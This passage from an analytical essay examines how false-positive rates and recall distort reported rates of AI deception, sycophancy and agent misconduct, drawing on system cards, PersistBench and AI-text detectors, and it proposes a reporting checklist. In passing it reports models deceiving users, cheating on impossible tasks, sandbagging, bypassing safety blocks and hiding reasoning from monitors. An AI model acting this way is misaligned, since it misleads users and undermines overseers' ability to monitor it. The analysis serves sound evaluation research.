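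The published precision of 81% can't apply to both models if the monitor's recall and false-positive rate were the same for both. If 81% of the flags on o3 were correct, the false-positive rate was about 0.96%, and 55% of the flags on gpt-5-thinking were correct. If instead 81% of the flags on gpt-5-thinking were correct, the false-positive rate was about 0.41%, and 92% of the flags on o3 were correct. Precision is lower for the model that deceives less because the monitor has fewer real cases to catch but raises about as many false flags. At a false-positive rate of 2%, about one in 20 flagged gpt-5-thinking responses would be deceptive.

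Whether some of the flags are correct also depends on what counts as deception. OpenAI sorted the flags into categories and found that gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3 in only one, where the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite. A reader who doesn't regard that as deception would count those flags as false positives.

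The card leaves out even more from its sycophancy results, where OpenAI gives the changes in prevalence but not the prevalences themselves. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main, the faster non-reasoning model, than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paid users. If these changes come from flag rates and the false-positive rate was the same for both models, the true fall among free users was between 69% and 100%, because false flags would have kept the new model's rate up.

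However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scorer measured the prevalence, gpt-5-main may have learned to avoid being flagged as well as to flatter less. Recall would then have been lower for gpt-5-main, and the true fall in sycophancy could have been smaller than 69%.

### A sycophancy judge with 83% precision

*PersistBench* tests whether stored notes about a user, such as their beliefs or profession, make a model defer to that user when it should answer objectively. A judge model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, scores each reply from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more count as failures. To check the judge, an annotator scored 50 replies on the same scale. As worked out earlier, the published precision of 83.33% and recall of 80.65% imply that the judge flagged 25 failures and missed 6, and that it wrongly flagged 5 acceptable replies and passed 14. These counts also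 reproduce the published kappa, 0.5378.

The reconstruction assumes that "positive" means sycophantic. If it meant acceptable, the same figures would describe a judge that wrongly flagged 6 of 31 acceptable replies, or 19%, with the same accuracy and kappa. *PersistBench* describes a similar judge's recall as its ability to identify problematic cases, so it treats failures as the positive class, and the earlier false-positive rate of 26% (interval 9% to 51%) stands. The paper's appendix charts the counts, but its discussion of the judge's errors doesn't mention this rate.

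The omission affects how the paper compares its judges. A second judge looks for cross-domain leakage, where a stored fact turns up in a conversation to which it is irrelevant. Its precision was only 68%, and *PersistBench* describes it as having a slight tendency to flag too much, while it calls the sycophancy judge well calibrated. But the published figures for the leakage judge imply that it flagged 8 of 32 acceptable replies, so the two false-positive rates are almost the same:

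| | Sycophancy judge | Leakage judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replies checked | 50 | 52 |
| Failures among them | 62% | 38% |
| Precision | 83% | 68% |
| Recall | 81% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 26% | 25% |
| Precision at a 5% base rate | 14% | 15% |

The sycophancy judge looks more precise because more of the replies used to check it were failures. At equal base rates, the leakage judge would be slightly more precise.

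The benchmark's main results count a question as failed if the judge flags any of three replies to it. With a false-positive rate of 26% and independent errors, a model that was never sycophantic would fail 1 − 0.74³, or about 60%, of the questions. The best of the 18 models tested, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

GPT-5.2 may still be sycophantic, because the judge's false-positive rate is so uncertain. When the judge scored only one reply per question, it flagged 36% of GPT-5.2's replies. Using the judge's measured recall, the corrected sycophancy rate is about 18% if the false-positive rate is 26%, and about 38% if it is 9%. If the false-positive rate is above 36%, the correction gives a negative number.

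The benchmark's controls provide better evidence about false flags. In one control, five models answered the sycophancy questions without seeing the stored notes, while the judge still saw them. The benchmark counts only sycophancy induced by memory, and notes that a model never saw can't have influenced its reply, so every flag was false. The average failure rate was still about 30%. *PersistBench* attributes this to the models' ordinary agreeableness and suggests that the judge may also have matched replies to beliefs the models had not been shown.

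A score on this benchmark should therefore be compared with roughly 30% rather than zero. Most models failed more than 90% of the questions, far above that baseline, so the conclusion that stored notes make models more sycophantic is well supported. As a further control, the researchers gave models a different user's notes, and failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%.

### What other measures leave out

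Researchers often describe a detector by its precision, accuracy, F1 score or kappa instead of its false-positive rate. All four depend on the share of positives in the test set. The following table shows how they would change for the *PersistBench* sycophancy judge if its recall stayed at 81% and its false-positive rate at 26%:

| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
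|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 62% (as tested) | 83% | 78% | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 14% | 74% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 3% | 74% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Precision is therefore hard to interpret without the share of positives in the test set. A reader needs both that share and the recall to calculate the false-positive rate from precision, as was possible for *PersistBench*. Without the share, OpenAI's 81% precision could correspond to a false-positive rate of 20% or of less than 1%.

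Accuracy changes little in the table, but a detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 38% on the original test set and 99% in the bottom row. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) gives accuracy and AUROC for detectors on five families of models, whose rates of sycophancy range from 11% for Gemini to 40% for Mistral. If the test data have the same mix, a detector that never flags anything would be 89% accurate on Gemini and 60% accurate on Mistral. An accuracy of 85% would then be a good result for Mistral, but for Gemini it would be worse than flagging nothing.

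As in Cherif's tests, a detector that flags everything can get a high F1 when positives are common. Flagging all 50 replies in the *PersistBench* check would give an F1 of 0.77, not far below the sycophancy judge's 0.82. The leakage judge's F1 was lower, at 0.76, but flagging everything in its test set would give only 0.56.

Kappa and raw agreement both treat false flags and misses alike, so neither shows which of them a judge tends to make. For example, OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors in GPT-5's responses, and validated it by having people assess the same claims. The human assessments agreed with the language model's on 75% of the claims.

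Suppose people judged 10% of the claims to be false. The grader disagreed with them on 25 claims in every 100, and at most 10 of those can be false claims that it accepted. It must therefore have marked at least 15 of the 90 true claims as false, a false-positive rate of 17% to 28%. If people judged 40% of the claims to be false, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 42%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than people did. Some of the apparent false positives were therefore probably real errors that people had missed, but the 75% agreement rate doesn't show how many.

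AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of positives and clean outputs, but it doesn't determine the false-positive rate or the recall at any threshold. Suppose the scores of clean outputs and of positives each follow a bell curve, and the AUROC is 0.95. If both curves are equally wide, the detector catches 50% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the curve for positives is half as wide as the curve for clean outputs, it catches 16%, and if it is twice as wide, 75%. Real detectors can do worse than in the equal-width case, as Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe did despite an AUROC above 0.95.

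Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix either, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge to compare models. One of their examples has two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 responses of which 83 were violations. The false-positive rates, F1 scores and precision below come from the published counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---:|---:|
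| Recall | 76% | 57% |
| False-positive rate | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Precision at a 1% base rate | 5% | 7% |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider Judge A better because its flag rate responds more strongly to a real difference between models. That is a good argument when violations are common, but when they are rare, Judge A's extra false flags also add random variation. By the usual variance formula, if two models' true violation rates were 1% and 2%, Judge B would need about 9% fewer responses than Judge A to detect the difference equally reliably. Judge B would also suit an operator who reads individual flags, because a larger share of its flags would be correct.

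Balanced accuracy is also insensitive to small changes in the false-positive rate, which matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. For a detector with 84% recall, it falls only from 0.915 to 0.910 when the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%. In the GPT-5 case, the same change would cut the estimated rate of deception for gpt-5-thinking from 1.3% to 0.12%. In April 2026, OpenAI added new monitoring results to the GPT-5 card, summarised by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the true-negative rate. The same change would lower g-mean² only from 0.83 to 0.82. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that any single measure should be accompanied by the underlying table of errors.

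### Whether errors cancel when one detector compares two models

One defence of raw flag rates is that the detector makes the same mistakes on every model, so the mistakes cancel in a comparison. This is partly true when recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both models. The difference between their flag rates is then

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*R* − *F*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂).

The false flags cancel from the difference, but the true difference is multiplied by *R* − *F*. With the *PersistBench* sycophancy judge, where *R* − *F* is 0.54, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.4. The less sycophantic model would still have the lower flag rate, apart from sampling error, so the defence works for rankings.

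False positives can distort the ratio between two models' flag rates. If one model is sycophantic in 4% of responses and another in 1%, a detector with 80% recall and a 4% false-positive rate flags about 7.0% and 4.8% of their responses. The first model is sycophantic four times as often as the second but is flagged only about 1.5 times as often. Without the false-positive rate, readers can't tell that the difference is larger than it looks.

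The defence fails if the detector makes different mistakes on different models. The raw verdicts in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen are a clear example, because the true answers are known. Besides biology and maths, the study covered law and engineering, and it used a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen (a minus sign means that Qwen was ahead):

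| Subject | True difference | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

If the error rates had been the same for both models, the measured differences would have been smaller than the true ones and, apart from sampling error, in the same direction. Instead, five of the eight comparisons ranked the wrong model higher, although the two in maths were close to a tie. Only two were accurate, and Fiedler attributes both to luck. In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models by nearly the same amount, and in engineering, Gemma 4 underestimated both by about the same amount.

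The biology result comes mainly from false positives. The judge Mistral Large marked 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong, but only 1% of Qwen's. It caught similar shares of their wrong answers, 35% for Gemma 3 and 40% for Qwen. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A model that often reached the right answer by incomplete reasoning would therefore get more false positives. Fiedler doesn't test this explanation, but if it holds, a difference in reasoning style could look like a difference in accuracy.

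*PersistBench* also contains evidence that a judge's error rates differ between models. Its sycophancy judge flagged 99% of Grok-4's replies when it scored one reply per question. Unless the judge flagged clean replies more often than sycophantic ones, its recall on Grok-4's replies must have been at least about 99%, allowing for sampling error. Its recall on the 50 checked replies was 81%, with a 95% interval that ends at about 93%. Grok-4's sycophancy may have been more blatant. In a separate check, people compared replies from eight models, and their ranking correlated strongly with the judge's failure rates (−0.88, where −1 would be a perfect match). This supports the benchmark's ranking, but a strong correlation is possible even if every model's rate is much too high.

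In the GPT-5 case, different error rates could in principle explain the whole fall in flags. Suppose both models deceived users in 2% of responses and the monitor's recall was 84% for both. The monitor would then need a false-positive rate of 3.2% on o3 and 0.43% on gpt-5-thinking to produce the published flag rates. That sevenfold gap is large, but the one in Fiedler's biology test was larger. Lee and colleagues note more generally that reported improvements may reflect a judge's errors rather than better models.

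OpenAI's other tests make this explanation unlikely. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. The rates were 61% and 11% with broken browsing tools, and 47% and 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome. False flags on a few per cent of clean responses can't account for gaps of 30 to 78 points. But OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure on these kinds of tasks, so the improvement may be smaller in ordinary conversations.

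Differences in recall can also distort a comparison, because a model looks better than it is when the monitor misses more of its deception. If the monitor had a false-positive rate of 0.5% on both models but caught 84% of o3's deception and only 42% of gpt-5-thinking's, the true rates of deception would be 5.1% and 3.9%. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from the monitor missing more deception. Recall could fall in this way if gpt-5-thinking's written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing.

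The results that OpenAI added in 2026 are some evidence against this. A monitor that read the models' reasoning had a higher g-mean², averaged over the test environments, on gpt-5-thinking than on o3. But g-mean² combines recall with the true-negative rate, so the monitor could have caught more of gpt-5-thinking's misconduct or raised fewer false flags on it. If it caught more, the 2025 flag rates would understate the fall in deception, and if it raised fewer false flags, they would overstate the fall in percentage points.

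## What to publish beside a detector's results

Readers have to calculate the false-positive rate behind the GPT-5 or *PersistBench* results from other figures, and for GPT-5 the calculation gives only a range. A developer that has measured the rate can spare readers this work with one paragraph and a table.

### A reporting list, filled in

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to track sycophancy in its chatbot. It labelled a sample of replies in May 2026 and uses the resulting error rates to correct each later month's flag rate. It could print this paragraph beside the result for June:

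> In June 2026, the detector flagged 600 of 10,000 replies (6.0%). It wrongly flags about 4.0% of non-sycophantic replies (80 of 2,000; 95% interval 3.2% to 5.0%) and catches about 80% of sycophantic ones (80 of 100; 71% to 87%). After correction for both kinds of error, an estimated 2.6% of replies were sycophantic (1.3% to 3.9%).

The table holds the details:

| Item | Entry for the invented detector | Why readers need it |
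|---|---|---|
| Definition | The reply endorses a user's claim or plan despite clear evidence against it. Warmth alone doesn't count. | A flag can be right under one definition and wrong under another |
| Detector | Judge model with its release date; version 3 of the prompt, printed in full | A new model or a reworded prompt can change both error rates |
| Unit of decision | One reply, read with the conversation before it | A rate per reply understates the rate per conversation |
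| Threshold | Score above 80 of 100, set on 1,000 other clean replies to keep the false-positive rate under 5% with 95% confidence | A threshold chosen on the test data makes the detector look better than it is |
| Clean set | 2,000 replies from a random sample of May's traffic, labelled by two people who had not seen the scores | Easy clean replies give a flattering rate |
| False positives | 80 of 2,000, or 4.0% (3.2% to 5.0%) | The count lets readers check the interval |
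| Recall | 36 of 48 sycophantic replies from the May sample; 44 of 52 from models told to flatter | Staged examples may be easier to catch |
| False positives by stratum | User gives no opinion: 15 of 1,500 (1%). Reply agrees with the user's opinion: 64 of 400 (16%). Reply disagrees: 1 of 100 (1%) | Readers can work out the rate for a different mix |
| Test mix | May sample: 2,000 clean, 48 sycophantic, 12 unclear and left out | Precision, accuracy and F1 mean little without it |
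| Raw and corrected rates | 6.0% flagged; 2.6% estimated (1.3% to 3.9%) | The raw rate can be compared with older raw rates, but only the corrected one estimates the behaviour |
| Dates | Labels from May 2026, scores from June 2026 | Error rates go out of date |

Outsiders will probably find the false-positive rates by stratum most useful. Suppose a tutoring company wants to use the same judge, and half of its clean replies agree with something the student said. The judge's false-positive rate on the company's replies would be about 8.5%, roughly twice the published 4.0%, so a flag rate of 6% would not be evidence of sycophancy.

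The split in the recall row matters less here. Recall was 75% on real replies and 85% on staged ones, but using 75% instead of the pooled 80% raises the June estimate only from 2.6% to 2.8%. The increase would be larger for a common behaviour.

A company that can't fill in a row should write "not measured". Otherwise readers can't tell whether the company never measured the figure or measured it and left it out.

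### What g-mean² shows and hides

OpenAI publishes both error rates for one group of tests, which measure how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* so that the correct label doesn't depend on the monitor. For example, some coding tasks are impossible, so a model whose code passes the checks must have cheated. Some maths problems can be solved only with one of a few theorems, so a correct answer means the model used one of them.

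Other tests compare runs with and without an added influence. In one, the model answers cybersecurity questions after being told that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of the subject. If it then does worse than without the warning, the monitor should find signs in the model's reasoning that the warning was the cause. The runs without the warning supply the clean outputs, so any flag on them is false. The monitor is told that the warning was present in those runs too, so it can't clear them just by reading its instructions.

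Guan and colleagues summarise the results with g-mean², the metric that OpenAI also used in its 2026 update to the GPT-5 card:

g-mean² = *R*(1 − *F*).

A monitor that flags half of all outputs at random scores 0.25. The tests with an added influence use an adapted version of this score that accounts for how much of the behaviour the influence caused.

They chose g-mean² because models misbehave at different rates, and those differences affect F1 and accuracy but not g-mean². In one of their examples, where recall and the true-negative rate are both 99%, F1 falls steeply as clean outputs become more common, while g-mean² stays at 0.98. They square the usual geometric mean so that failures count more heavily. Their monitors' true-negative rates are often close to 100%, so g-mean² is usually close to recall.

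This stability is useful for comparing models, but it also means that g-mean² can't show how many flags are correct. In the same example, half of the flags would be wrong at a base rate of 1%, and g-mean² would still be 0.98. Two monitors can have the same g-mean² and be suited to quite different jobs. For a million outputs with a base rate of 0.1%:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
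| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| g-mean² | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 810 |
| False flags | 99,900 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 89% |

Few teams could use monitor A to find individual cases, because reviewers would have to read over a hundred flags for each correct one. A reader who knows only that g-mean² is 0.81 can't tell which monitor it describes, since the false-positive rate could be anything up to 19%.

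G-mean² is also a poor guide to setting a threshold when the behaviour is rare. For the invented sycophancy detector from the first section, it is 0.60 at a threshold of 90, 0.78 at 70 and 0.85 at 50. An operator who maximised it would choose 50 and flag 10% of clean responses, even if only one response in 1,000 were sycophantic.

### Two rates are better than one product

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports g-mean² and also gives recall and the true-negative rate separately. Two tests on health questions, in which GPT-5.5 was harder to monitor than its predecessors, show why the separate rates are useful.

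In one test, the monitor checked whether the model had used a piece of evidence. The true-negative rate fell modestly. OpenAI staff read the false positives and found that the model had considered the answer the evidence pointed to but then given a different one. The monitor had mistaken considering the answer for choosing it. Telling the monitor to identify the model's final answer first helped only a little.

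In the other test, recall fell. The model's reasoning treated a patient's self-diagnosis with caution, sometimes raising the possibility that it was a trap, and did not cite it as a reason. Yet the model chose that diagnosis more often when the patient had suggested it. The monitor interpreted the reasoning sensibly, but the influence wasn't visible there. A better monitor might fix the problem in the first test but probably not this one. On g-mean² alone, the two tests would have shown similar declines.

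How researchers select positive cases can also create an apparent decline. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a test of deliberate underperformance in which monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. They estimated each question's effect from 30 runs with the added influence and 30 without, and kept every question where the estimate was above zero. A question on which the influence had no effect meets that criterion about half the time by chance. The monitor then lost marks on such questions for failing to find an effect that didn't exist.

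They now use 60% of the runs to select questions with a clear effect and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. With this rule, too few questions qualified late in training to report a score, and the apparent drop disappeared. A report on a detector should therefore state how the positives were chosen as well as how many there were.

In the same post, Guan and colleagues leave out the result of any test without an added influence if it has fewer than three positive cases. Three is still very few, since a monitor that catches three out of three could have a recall anywhere from 29% to 100%. But because the minimum is stated, readers at least know why a result is missing.

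### Monitors of real use

The practice is less complete for the monitors OpenAI uses to look for misconduct in its models' everyday work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

The GPT-5.5 card describes one such monitor, which grades the severity of coding agents' conduct from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4. The card gives the monitor's recall and the size of the test set, as the list above recommends. The monitor gave a grade of at least 3 in 97.6% of verdicts on 21 real internal transcripts that people had labelled severity 3, and in 69% of verdicts on 63 borderline transcripts.

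The 97.6% is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI got its 210 verdicts by running the monitor ten times on each of only 21 transcripts. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the exact confidence interval for recall would extend down to 84%.

OpenAI also tested how well the monitor would catch kinds of misconduct that its prompt doesn't mention, by removing one category from the prompt at a time. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a grade of at least 2, but fewer than half got a 3. OpenAI was frank to publish this result, which implies that reviewers who read only grades 3 and 4 would miss most cases of a new kind.

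The card's text gives no false-positive rate beside these recall figures. When OpenAI reran internal tasks with GPT-5.5, the monitor graded about 0.01% of responses as severity 3, and this flag rate is again an upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

False positives also complicate the card's results on deception in ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI believes removing personal details from conversations may have caused false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. Reporting this possibility is better than omitting it, but a labelled sample from each model would show whether false positives explain the increase.

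### Half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similar monitor for one of its main safety comparisons. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. A language model simulated the responses to their tool calls. The monitor graded 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) 3 or higher.

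The card describes this both as 53% fewer flags and as 53% fewer "severity level 3 actions". As with the GPT-5 figures, the two reductions can differ. If 25 of the flags on each model were false, the number of correct flags would have fallen from 48 to 9, a reduction of 81%. The 53% reduction in flags is also subject to chance, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are treated as independent.

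Uncertainty about recall is more serious. OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misconduct but only 42% of Astra's, and raised no false flags, both models would have misbehaved about equally often.

Other tests in the card make such a complete cancellation unlikely, because they measure what the models did. When a safety check had blocked a command, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When a warning or an access restriction stood in the way of a task, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are evidence that the improvement is real, but the tests use chosen situations, so they don't measure how large it is in ordinary work.

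The monitor also has a grade of 4, for conduct that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that every grade of 4 outside synthetic tests has been a false positive. To calculate a rate, a reader would need to know how many there were and how many transcripts the monitor graded.

Publishing the missing figures would take little extra work, because the comparison has only 107 flags of grade 3 or higher. Reviewers could read all of them and count the wrong ones for each model. Dividing that count by the model's 54,218 tasks would give almost exactly the false-positive rate, since nearly all the tasks were clean at that severity.

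### What medical researchers already report

Medical journals have used a checklist of this kind for years. The 2015 version of STARD, which covers studies of how accurately a test detects a disease, has 30 items. Under it, researchers should describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, and state whether they fixed the cut-off in advance or explored several. They should also publish a table of test results against the true condition, with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures. All of this applies to detectors of AI behaviour almost unchanged.

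STARD also includes an item on whether the people who established the true condition knew the test result. For a detector, this means reporting whether labellers saw its verdicts.

Some of its other requests are less common in work on language models, such as describing how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and what other conditions the remaining patients had. For a sycophancy detector, that would mean describing how blatant the sycophantic replies were and how many of the clean ones were nearly sycophantic. Readers could then tell if the detector had been tested only on easy cases, such as gross flattery and recipes.

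Another request is for a diagram showing how many participants dropped out at each stage of the study. Fujikawa and Sato's procedure discarded up to a quarter of the answers to one dataset, and Li and Liu left out 40 disputed summaries in one test. Both disclosed this, but a diagram would show the losses to readers who look only at the final rate.

STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of STARD, covers diagnostic tests that use AI. Researchers who follow it give more detail on where their data came from, how the data were labelled and how they separated development data from test data. They also report how accuracy differs between groups of patients, much as a detector's rates are reported by stratum here.

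Some medical reporting items need adapting. STARD includes an item on the time between the test and the check of the patient's true condition, because a disease can progress in the meantime. A stored transcript doesn't change, but a supplier can update the judge between the day a company measures the judge's error rates and the day it scores the transcripts. The dates in the reporting list serve the same purpose as the STARD item.

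### Detectors of AI-written text

Outsiders have measured the false-positive rates of detectors of AI-written text quite thoroughly. Human-written texts for these tests are easy to find, because a text published before language models were widely available is almost certainly human. Clean examples are harder to find for a sycophancy detector, because a reply's date doesn't show whether it is sycophantic.

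*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open-source one. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including novels, news articles, blogs, reviews and CVs. Four language models each wrote a matching set.

The commercial companies don't disclose the thresholds they use to reach a verdict, and the same score can mean different things on different detectors. Jabarian and Imas therefore compared the detectors under a "policy cap", a maximum false-positive rate that the user chooses. They adjusted each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate on the human passages was within the cap, and then measured how much AI-written text the detector missed. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without missing many more AI passages.

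They also tried a cap of 0.01%, at which Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' text. But 0.01% of 1,992 passages is less than one, so this cap meant flagging none of them, and the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%. They set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the rates, so the results are probably somewhat better than a user would get on new text.

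Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors that were available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All of the authors had substantial work published before 2022. It counted each detector's own verdict at its default setting. The table compares its results with the rates that Jabarian and Imas found at a threshold of 0.5:

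| Detector | Jabarian and Imas, 1,992 passages | Epoch AI, 495 passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% (0 flags) |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% (0 flags) |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3.8% (19 flags) |

GPTZero and Originality.ai rank in a different order from one study to the other. The studies used different detector versions, passages and ways of setting the threshold, so the figures don't show which of these caused the change. A buyer who saw "0.1% false positives" without a version, a date or a description of the text could find a much higher rate in use.

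Epoch AI's breakdown by genre shows that fiction accounted for 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false flags. The detector flagged 10% of the 165 fiction passages, with an interval of 6% to 15%, and about 1% of blogs and scientific texts.

Epoch AI published its counts and described its sample, so readers can do calculations that it didn't. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages, which would put their false-positive rates below about 0.6% if the passages were independent. Epoch AI points out that passages by the same author aren't fully independent. In the extreme case, where a detector treats all five of an author's passages alike, there are only 99 independent cases and the upper limit is about 3%.

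Epoch AI also explains how it treated "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero sometimes give to text they classify as partly human and partly AI. It would have counted a "Mixed" verdict on human text as an error, but there were none. On text in which a model imitated a particular author, counting "Mixed" as a detection would have reduced Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1%. Similarly, a report on a sycophancy judge would explain how it counts replies that the judge calls borderline.

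### Reasons for not publishing

Developers have some reasonable grounds for keeping error rates private. One is that publishing them could help people or models evade the detector. Some evidence supports this concern. In one evaluation of Astra, just telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write disproportionately less, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result.

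A false-positive rate is little help to someone trying to evade a detector. The prompt, the threshold and examples of missed cases would help far more. A developer can withhold those and still publish the number of false flags, the size of the clean set and a description of both. Companies that sell text detectors keep their thresholds secret, but outsiders have still measured the detectors' false-positive rates.

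Recall is riskier to publish, especially by category, because it shows which misconduct the detector is likely to miss. OpenAI nevertheless published the weakness of its GPT-5.5 monitor on unfamiliar categories. A developer that considers this too risky could publish only overall recall and give the figures for each category to an outside auditor.

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold transcripts than to withhold rates. Guan and colleagues released most of their test sets but withheld those that rely on private or restricted data. Their published system cards can still include results from those tests. A count such as 80 in 2,000 doesn't expose anyone's conversation. If a stratum has so few users that its count might, the developer can merge it with another.

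If the transcripts aren't published, readers have to trust the developer's labels. An auditor could help by drawing the sample, labelling it without seeing the detector's verdicts and publishing the counts. This would work less well if the developer chose the sample, because the developer could leave out the near misses.

Developers who publish a flag rate should publish the false-positive rate for the same period beside it, with the date and the version of the detector. Error rates soon go out of date, but flag rates do so just as quickly, and developers publish those. Jabarian and Imas don't expect their own results to last, since detectors and language models both keep changing, and they recommend regular public audits, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

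The cost of labelling is a serious obstacle to showing that a false-positive rate is very low. At five minutes per transcript, checking the 300 clean outputs needed to show that a rate is below 1% takes 25 hours. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 250 hours, and long agent transcripts would take much more than five minutes each. A small team might reasonably publish a wide interval from 300 outputs instead of a narrow one from 3,000.

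If a monitor raises few flags, though, reviewers may already have done most of the labelling. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4. If they record whether each flag was correct, the company already has the counts it needs to calculate the false-positive rate at that threshold.
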